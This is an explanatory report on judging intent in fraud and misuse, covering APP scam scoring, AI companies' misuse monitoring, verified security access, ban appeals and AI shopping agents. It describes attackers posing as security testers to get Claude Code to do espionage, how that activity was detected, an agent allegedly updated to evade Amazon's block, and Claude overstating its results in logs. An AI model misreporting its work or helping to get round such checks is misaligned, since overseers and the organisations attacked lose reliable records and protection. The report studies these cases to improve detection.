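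The most recent figures from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) cover the scheme's first 18 months, up to 31 March 2026. Banks reimbursed £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. They rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough. But nearly a third of the approximately 438,300 claims were outside the scheme.

UK Finance also counts international payments and larger companies, so its reimbursement rate is lower. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that, by UK Finance's count, victims lost another £316 million (coincidentally the same figure) in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. They got back £205.7 million, or 65%.

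An independent review found no evidence that refunds make people significantly more careless, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

### Combining the signals

Checking the sender's identity can't expose an APP scam, so a bank has to look at the payment's circumstances. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank sees four warning signs in the same payment. The bank multiplies the starting odds by each sign's likelihood ratio in turn. All the numbers here are invented.

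| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a scam | Chance of a scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| The customer has never paid this account | 5 | 5 to 9,999 | 0.05% |
| The amount is unusual for her | 4 | 20 to 9,999 | 0.2% |
| She is on a phone call | 20 | 400 to 9,999 | 3.8% |
| The receiving account is newly opened | 10 | 4,000 to 9,999 | 29% |

No sign raises the chance above 0.2% by itself, but together the four raise it almost three-thousandfold. A bank can get the same result by adding points, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In base 10, the four signs add 0.7, 0.6, 1.3 and 1.0 points, or 3.6 in total. Adding that to the −4 points for the starting odds gives −0.4, or odds of about 0.4 to 1.

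The bank needs help to see some of these signs. UK mobile networks already send banks real-time warning signals under a scheme called Scams Signal. Only the bank that opened the receiving account can supply the account's age. That is also the only one of the four facts that the customer probably doesn't know, so telling her could change her mind, while repeating the amount back to her would not.

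The 29% is too high if the signs tend to occur together in honest payments, because multiplying the ratios treats each sign as independent evidence. For example, people who buy a used car or hire a builder often send an unusual amount to a new payee, and they may be on the phone with the payee at the time to take down the account number.

Suppose, for example, that every scam payment and 20% of honest ones go to a new payee, which gives the ratio of 5. Suppose also that 80% of scam payments and 20% of honest ones are for an unusual amount, which gives the ratio of 4. If the two signs were independent, both would appear in 4% of honest payments (20% of 20%), and their combined ratio would be 80 ÷ 4 = 20. But if half of honest payments to new payees are for unusual amounts, both signs appear in 10% of honest payments, so the combined ratio is only 8 and the chance of a scam falls from 29% to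 14%.

Dependence can push the estimate the other way if the signs cluster more strongly in scams than in honest payments. Instead of guessing, a bank can count how often each combination of signs appeared in past scams and past honest payments, or train a model to estimate this. The bank can then check whether about 14% of the payments that scored 14% were scams.

Criminals can keep the score low by being patient. Romance scams in 2025 involved an average of 9.7 payments and usually started with small ones. By the time the victim sends a large sum, the payee is no longer new, and a gradual increase may not look unusual. If the phone call and the new receiving account were the only evidence, the chance of a scam in the example would be at most 2%.

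### Warning, delay or block

The right response depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a payment is a scam, S the money that a response would save on average if it is, and C the cost of the response if the payment is honest. The expected benefit is

p × S − (1 − p) × C

Suppose that, for a £2,000 payment, an on-screen warning stops 10% of scams, a delay with a phone call stops 50%, and a block stops 95%. The costs below are also invented and represent, respectively, a few seconds of irritation, an afternoon's wait, and a payment that never arrives.

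| Response | Saved if it is a scam | Cost if it is honest | Best when the chance of a scam is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | £200 | £0.50 | 0.25% to 2.4% |
| Delay and phone call | £1,000 | £20 | 2.4% to 16.7% |
| Block | £1,900 | £200 | Above 16.7% |

The bank should block the payment if the score is 29%, but at the corrected score of 14% it should delay the payment and call the customer. At the patient criminal's score of 2%, it would only give a warning. So a bank that treats overlapping signs as independent will block payments from honest customers when it should have delayed them and called.

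These thresholds change with the payment. If £20,000 is at stake and the costs of interfering stay the same, blocking becomes the best choice at about 2%. But those costs may be higher if the money is a deposit on a house and the seller has another buyer.

A bank's decisions about when to intervene also depend on who pays for the scam. Before refunds became compulsory, a bank that let a scam through could often leave the loss with the customer, so it had less reason to intervene. Now the two banks usually share the loss, while most of the harm from a wrongful block falls on the honest customer, which could tempt a bank to block too many payments. The receiving bank's half of the loss has a clearer justification, because the regulator wants that bank to do more about the accounts that fraudsters use.

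The phone call may also be less effective than the 50% given in the table. Mrs Philipp confirmed both of her transfers when Barclays rang. A victim coached by a criminal will give much the same answers as an honest customer, so a "yes" is weak evidence. The bank may learn more by asking what the payment is for and checking the answer.

### Finding out which payments were scams

A bank estimates likelihood ratios from past payments that it has labeled as scams or as legitimate. Most scam labels start with a customer's complaint, which the bank then investigates. Until somebody complains, a scam is usually recorded as an ordinary payment. Mrs Philipp would have called her first transfer legitimate on the day she made it, and for more than two weeks afterwards.

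UK Finance says it can take years for people to realize that an investment or a romance was fake. Purchase scams tend to come to light sooner, because the buyer notices that the parcel hasn't come. A model trained on last month's complaints will therefore learn more about purchase scams than about romance scams. It will also learn to classify romance scam payments as safe, because the unreported ones are treated as legitimate in its training data. A bank can wait for more complaints before training its model, but by then the criminals may have changed their methods.

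Late reports also make it hard to tell whether the refund rules have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reported that scam losses through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rules began. UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025.

Frontier counted scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counted them by the date the bank closed the claim, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* explains. UK Finance objects that payment dates alone give an incomplete picture, which is fair because some victims from the year Frontier studied may not have come forward yet. But UK Finance's 2025 total includes scams that began in earlier years. The two counts also cover different payments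 and compare different periods, so the timing of complaints may explain only part of the gap between them.

Labels can be wrong as well as late. If the bank believes the teacher's story about the landlord, it will record a payment to her brother as a scam. If a victim is too ashamed to complain, the scam is wrongly labeled "honest." Refund decisions are a poor substitute for labels, because a bank may reject a claim over a real scam when the money went abroad or the customer waited 14 months to claim.

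The bank may also never learn whether a blocked payment was a scam or a legitimate payment, such as a gift to a nephew, if the customer gives up after the block. It can hardly release a random sample of suspected scams to find out, because customers could lose their savings. It can instead investigate a sample of blocked payments by asking the receiving bank about the account and contacting the customer again a few weeks later.

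### What the checks cost honest customers

If 1 payment in 10,000 is a scam, a bank that watches for phone calls has to monitor 9,999 honest payments for every scam. The fact that a customer is talking to a doctor or a divorce lawyer can be private even if nobody hears the call. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, recommends in a foreword to UK Finance's report that banks analyze how people use their accounts and pool data to connect transactions across institutions. This could well expose scams that no single bank would notice, but it would also give more organizations a detailed view of people's habits.

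A mistake in shared data can follow a customer from one bank to another. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reported that the UK's National Fraud Database received over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026. If just 1% of those entries were wrong, the database would have gained over 2,200 false records in six months.

Wrongful blocks are a more immediate problem. If a bank blocked every payment with a 14% chance of being a scam, it would stop about six honest payments for each scam. One of the six might be a tenant's first month's rent, due that day. If she can prove what the payment is for, someone at the bank needs the authority to release it before she loses the flat.

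Banks can limit some of the intrusion by asking for less information. A mobile network could tell a bank whether a customer is on a call without revealing the other number or her call history. The bank could also ask only about payments that already look suspicious. In the example, a new payee and an unusual amount together raise the chance of a scam to only 0.2%, but a bank that asked only when it saw both signs would skip the check for at least 90% of honest payments.

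## Misuse monitoring at AI companies

An AI company's users are all using its own AI, as at Rytr, so the company has to judge their purpose from evidence other than provenance. It can often read the whole conversation, whereas a bank sees a customer's payment but not the messages that persuaded her to send it. But the AI company can't see what the user does with the answers.

### A tester and an intruder ask for the same script

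Suppose a user gives a chatbot the address of a hospital's login page and asks for a script that checks whether a newly announced flaw affects it. The hospital may have hired her to find weaknesses before criminals do (penetration testing), or she may be planning to steal patient records. She needs the same script either way. The two cases differ in whether she has a contract with the hospital, and that information isn't in the chatbot's input.

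A user could say that she works for a security firm, but an intruder can type the same sentence just as easily. If 60% of testers and 60% of intruders offer this explanation, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't change the odds that she is an intruder. If 90% of intruders offer it because they expect the model to doubt them, and the rate among testers is still 60%, the explanation raises those odds by half.

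An admission of bad intent is far more informative, since honest testers have no reason to make one. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals but still forbids any request with stated malicious intent.

A professional record is harder to fake than a written claim, but it doesn't settle questions of intent or legitimacy either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an intruder who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, the intruder had a genuine record of helping both victims.

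### Espionage presented as security testing

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations' systems. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic concluded that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group gathering intelligence.

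The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

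Those approvals would look much the same in a well-run test, where a supervisor signs off on each risky step. But the operators had no authority to approve anything, because the systems belonged to other people.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second. That speed showed that software was doing the work, which is not suspicious in itself, since an honest testing firm's agents would run just as fast. Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote out, a sign that it was sorting through stolen information rather than explaining something to a user. This is better evidence of purpose, because a tester usually needs only to show that a system can be breached and has no need to read all the data in it.

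The logs were an unreliable record of the damage because Claude often overstated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Investigators therefore had to confirm which break-ins had really happened. Over ten days they banned accounts as they found them and notified the affected organizations. A targeted organization is also the best source on whether a break-in was authorized, because it knows whether it hired anyone.

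Anthropic did not explain how it had identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and published no network addresses or files that other investigators could compare with their own, so outsiders have to take some of its account on trust. But the break-ins were unauthorized regardless of who sponsored them, so the case for banning the accounts doesn't depend on that attribution.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state spies to a lone political activist. It concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by their orchestration, roughly how they coordinated an operation, rather than by their technical skill. This helps investigators decide which banned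 accounts matter most. But the study included only banned accounts, so it can't show how well orchestration separates abusers from honest users. Plenty of honest engineers also coordinate teams of AI agents.

### Copying a model with ordinary questions

Distillation means training a weaker AI model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

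Many of the requests looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which an ordinary user might also request. The volume per account was not necessarily unusual either. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

The requests looked suspicious when Anthropic examined them together. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Technical details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts it linked to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

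Most of these signs could be innocent on their own. An employer may pay for 200 staff with one card, those staff may all start work at nine, and many customers try a new model on its first day. It is much harder to explain why hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers would share a card, a timetable and a prompt.

Anthropic's September report names four more companies and gives much larger totals:

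| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |
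| SenseTime | not named | no total |

The report also describes a case in which the people who wrote the requests and the company that sent them had different purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from Moonshot's Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. The customers were asking real questions for their own reasons, so even someone who knew each customer's intent perfectly would have found nothing wrong with most of the requests.

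False identities and a forbidden location were enough for Anthropic to ban these accounts, because its terms prohibit fraudulent accounts and it does not offer Claude commercially in China. It did not have to prove that anyone was training a model. The public accusation against a named rival requires much more evidence, because it depends on who controlled the accounts and what they did with the answers.

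Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes a response from the accused companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed the February accusation within a long-running debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Anthropic is not neutral in that debate, because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the February announcement to argue for keeping US restrictions on chip exports. It says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases, but it doesn't name those companies, and the payment records and most of the technical evidence remain private.

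Finding Claude's text in a rival's training data would not resolve the dispute either. Anthropic says SenseTime's data included conversations bought from outside vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other services. A watermark could perhaps show that Claude had produced the text, but not whether SenseTime knew how the vendors had obtained it or whether the people in those conversations had agreed to the sale.

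### What a single conversation leaves out

Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which the gap between the text and its purpose was even clearer. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people, all run by Claude, talked to at least 25,000 real users. The operators charged for messages and advertised the service as fully human, but neither fact was visible in the conversations, which looked like the role-play many people knowingly enjoy with chatbots.

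Whether the messages came from AI mattered a great deal to the apps' users. A detector that identified a man's match as software would have exposed the central lie to him, though about a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, hired partly to make video calls. Anthropic already knew that Claude was writing the messages, so the same finding would have been useless to it, and it needed to know what the apps' operators had told their customers.

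Companies therefore keep records that let them compare requests over time. OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse by customers who connect their own software to its models. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers with its Fable 5 model, including customers to whom it had previously promised to store nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because serious misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts.

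In the hospital example, a history might show that the user spent Monday agreeing on the limits of the test, Tuesday running it and Wednesday writing up repairs. Or it might show that she made the same request about each of 40 hospitals and then asked how to sell medical records. The second history is strong evidence of crime, but the first is only moderate evidence of honesty, since a careful intruder could also ask for a repair report.

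An account's history can also implicate the wrong person. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model, and mixed the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners. A company that judged those accounts by their requests alone would have blamed the victims. A sudden change in what an account does or where it connects from may reveal the theft, but only if the company knows the account's normal activity.

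Biology raises a different problem, because a user's purpose can be mixed even when their identity and full history are clear. One researcher used Claude to build a catalog of animal venoms for developing painkillers, but the same catalog could have helped someone design a paralyzing agent. Anthropic concluded that "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user" in such technical fields. It banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

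Institutional ties can suggest misuse, but many people who have them are innocent. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Treating the connection as proof of bad intent would have been wrong in most of these cases.

### Finding patterns without reading the prompts

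The longer a company keeps conversations, the more private material its staff could read. According to Anthropic's September report, for example, investigators found surveillance footage of a person who was being tracked among the requests that Moonshot had forwarded. They also found working passwords that an engineer had exposed while building a system for a Chinese state-owned company. The engineer had no way of knowing that the material was going to Anthropic.

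Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot accept such retention, and many want "zero data retention," under which the AI company discards each request after answering it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions. Anthropic soon softened its rule after business customers objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Both companies have since been developing ways to look for patterns without their own staff reading the conversations.

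OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's version, Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related requests. If they find a possible threat, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

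This protects the customer's secrets, but it also keeps OpenAI's staff from seeing the details they would need to judge purpose. An alert about an attack on a hospital would look the same whether the attacker was a hired tester or a thief. The tester's firm can appeal by sharing its contract and the relevant conversations, so it may have to disclose some of its client's private information to show that the work was legitimate.

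Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also keeps the records in the customer's cloud account, but it sends alerts to the customer's staff for review. Those staff are well placed to recognize a stolen key or a rogue employee, and they may know at once that the hospital test was authorized. The arrangement is weaker if the organization itself is the culprit, because the alert then goes to the people it concerns. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what would happen in that case, though it says only eligible customers can use the service. The company planned to make the service broadly available in autumn 2026.

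Abusers also use privacy protections. Anthropic found that a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries had used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests. OpenAI can make an exception to zero retention when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. After notifying a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify, it can store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

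Individuals get less protection than companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

### Verified access for security professionals

If a company can't tell from a request who is asking, it can verify users beforehand. In *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, Tarre (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its verification program in April 2026 to thousands of individual security professionals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October. Both companies refuse approved users less often but keep some safeguards.

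| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | What the company considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing attack code | Organizations | Also accreditation, certifications or past test reports |
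| Anthropic Specialized Access | Tests of power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organizations | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | Identity, risk, intended use and potential benefit to cybersecurity |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments | Organizations | The same general factors |

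Anthropic publishes the more detailed requirements. A testing firm can be considered for the Red Team level if it has one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and recent proof of client work. An individual applying for Defense Access may have to show a passport and take a live selfie.

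These documents are better evidence than a sentence in a prompt because an intruder would have to forge them or spend months earning them. But they describe the applicant rather than the job, so an accreditation can show that the firm in the hospital example is real but not that the hospital hired it this week. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI limits users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. These rules give the companies grounds to act against users who lied, but the companies still rely largely on the user's word about each test.

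Anthropic approves a firm's tests of its own systems separately from the firm's work for clients, so the hospital tester's firm would need a second approval, for external use. This lets Anthropic ask who operates the model and what clients receive, but it approves the service as a whole, not each hospital.

Some invented numbers show who bears the cost of such a filter. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 8,000 work for established firms, 1,900 are honest independent researchers and 100 are intruders. The program admits 95% of the first group, 40% of the second and 2% of the third:

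| Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 from established firms | 7,600 | 400 |
| 1,900 independent researchers | 760 | 1,140 |
| 100 intruders | 2 | 98 |

The program reduces the share of intruders from 1 in 100 applicants to about 1 in 4,200 approved users, which is an excellent result. It also turns away 1,540 honest people, or about 16 for every intruder it stops. Nearly three-quarters of these honest people are independents.

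The real programs share this tendency. Neither company lets individuals apply for its Red level. OpenAI's Blue level keeps the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so independent researchers can't get reduced refusals on them through the individual process. Anthropic is more generous here, because Defense Access includes its powerful Mythos models. Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours, under the earlier version of the program. In the newsletter's view, the deciding factor was public work tied to a specific organization, which a student looking for a first bug doesn't have.

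Some of the pseudonymous newcomers who report flaws to curl might well refuse to hand over a passport or accept the data retention that Anthropic normally requires of everyone in its program. They can still use ordinary models to review code and fix known problems. For more advanced work, they may turn to a model with weaker safeguards, where nobody would monitor them or the intruders.

### Who checks the bans?

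Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives the latest figures, and an earlier Anthropic report gives those for 2025:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
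| Successful share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but their success rate roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or become more willing to admit mistakes. The totals don't show which explanation is right, because they combine bans for repeated misuse with bans for signing up from an unsupported country or breaking other terms.

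It is also hard to work out how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 that Anthropic overturned are 0.37% of the total. If the other bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since someone who runs 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest users will not have appealed, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected appeals from others.

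A mistaken ban may hurt an honest user more than a correct ban hurts a professional abuser. The tester could lose access in the middle of a job. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of its ban, and the networks behind the model copying replaced each closed account with another.

Anthropic's Safeguards team both designs the detection systems and investigates appeals. In Orion Newby's case, the judge objected that the appeal went back to the person who had made the original decision. A large team can give the appeal to someone new, but that person still works for the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic's rules for verified access similarly let it narrow or withdraw approval "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

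Outsiders check some prominent cases. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from independent researchers, who also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Microsoft had separately described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that appears in one of Anthropic's espionage cases. Ordinary bans get much less scrutiny. Anthropic publishes reports on moderation and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they cover only certain features of Claude.ai.

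An independent auditor could examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed, and estimate how many were wrong. The auditor would need to see private conversations and some of the company's detection methods, so the sample would have to be small and the access strictly limited. Even a few hundred cases would narrow the estimated number of wrong bans, which ranges from 42,000 to 1.2 million.

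## AI agents on other people's websites

An AI company can see what a user asks for but not what happens afterwards, while the operator of a website that the AI agent visits can see every click but not the instructions behind them.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy an electric kettle for no more than $60. The agent logs in to her account at an online shop, compares a few models, puts one in the basket and pays with her saved card. The shop might want to know five things about the visit:

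| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the visitor automated? | Typing, scrolling and mouse movements |
| Whose agent is it? | A signature from the company that runs the agent |
| Did the customer authorize this purchase? | Her instructions and any limits she approved |
| Does the shop permit it? | The shop's terms and any agreement with the agent's operator |
| Does it do harm? | What the purchase costs the customer, the shop and other people |

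Whether the customer authorized a purchase, whether the shop permits agents, and whether the purchase harms anyone else are separate questions, and answering one rarely settles another. If the agent buys a toaster by mistake, the customer didn't authorize the purchase, even if the shop allows agents. If the shop bans agents, her authorization to buy a kettle doesn't give the agent the shop's permission. And a purchase acceptable to both the customer and the shop can still hurt someone else, as when a reseller's agent buys forty concert tickets from a site that sets no limit per buyer.

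The leading US court case about shopping agents concerns a conflict between the customer's permission and the shop's.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

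Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, says Perplexity declined to add a label to the Assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. Its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to evade it. Amazon sued that November.

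Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and accept a site's decision on whether to admit them. Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Perplexity also said that users' login details stay on their own devices and never reach its servers. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Amazon was developing its own shopping agents, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) noted, and Perplexity wants people to shop through its browser. An agent that goes straight to a product may also skip the advertising Amazon sells, which Perplexity called "pervasive," according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

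Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and on a similar California law. A 2016 precedent supported Amazon's position. In Facebook's suit against a company called Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, held that a site can revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) points out that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents.

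On 9 March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found that Amazon had not authorized the access and that users' permission made no difference, though she considered it a close question, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

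Perplexity warned in its appeal that the injunction would let platforms use criminal laws to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The digital rights group EFF filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

The Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction on 4 August 2026 without deciding whether the user's permission outweighs Amazon's. It asked instead who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchange information with the browser, but only the browser contacts Amazon, so the court held that the user accesses the store with the Assistant's help. The Assistant couldn't break the law itself because the statute applies to people and organizations, and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person." The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal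 liability.

Under this reasoning, the result depends on where the Assistant runs, which the shopper may never notice. If it ran on Perplexity's servers and contacted Amazon from there, the woman could give the same instruction and receive the same kettle, but Perplexity would have a much weaker defense. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer agents to avoid connecting to websites directly from their own servers.

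Amazon's refusal also still has some force under the ruling. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) was published with comments by the law professor Eric Goldman, who quotes a footnote in which the court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The court declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

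Goldman sees drawbacks whichever way courts resolve the remaining claims. If sites can attach legal consequences to any condition, people may face serious liability for not checking whether they have permission to visit. But Amazon had made its refusal clear, and sites need a way to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software, as he understands it, ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats. By the August reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have pursued the brokers instead.

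Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Since the August ruling depended on what those servers do, the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon can prove it. The courts have so far ruled only on the temporary order, not on Amazon's underlying claims.

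Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaking conditions the customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

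An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. The comparison is partly fair, but a delivery app usually places the order through its own account, while Muse's user is already Amazon's customer. Amazon could recognize Muse well enough to block it, but that didn't settle whether a customer should be able to choose her own assistant.

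### Signed requests

Websites have long recognized useful software partly by the name it declares, which any program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, adds a cryptographic signature. The company that operates an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other in a directory on its website. Each time the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to sign a few details, including the site's name and the signature's expiry time. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature.

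A copied signature works only on the original site, because it covers that site's name, and only for a short time. A thief who steals the private key can create new signatures for any site until the operator replaces the key.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures to let a shop recognize an approved agent and tell whether it is there to browse or to pay. This helps the shop apply its own rules, such as admitting agents from two operators and limiting how many pages agents from a third can load. The shop may also know whom to call when something goes wrong.

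The signature doesn't show what the customer wanted. Suppose an operator's agents make a million purchases, of which 1,000 involve stolen accounts. All the requests carry a valid signature, so the signature's likelihood ratio for fraud among this operator's customers is 1.

A missing signature is weak evidence too. Many honest operators may not have adopted the standard, and others have a reason to avoid it, because identifying an agent makes it easier to block. Perplexity's refusal to label the Assistant shows that this reason can be strong even for a well-known company with customers.

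When an agent doesn't sign its requests, a site can try to work out whose it is from its behavior. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examines the timing of agents' traffic, details of their network connections and how they interact with pages. This gives the site a statistical estimate, but not the proof that a signature would provide.

### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in 2025, records what the customer approved in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop that she authorized a purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that she authorized the charge. Mandates can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one finished basket. The card networks are building related systems, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which gives an agent a token to use instead of the customer's card number.

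The version of AP2 released in April 2026 lets an agent buy something after the customer has left. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the steps. If the shop also used Web Bot Auth, the woman's purchase could go like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one electric kettle, from either of two named shops, at no more than $60.
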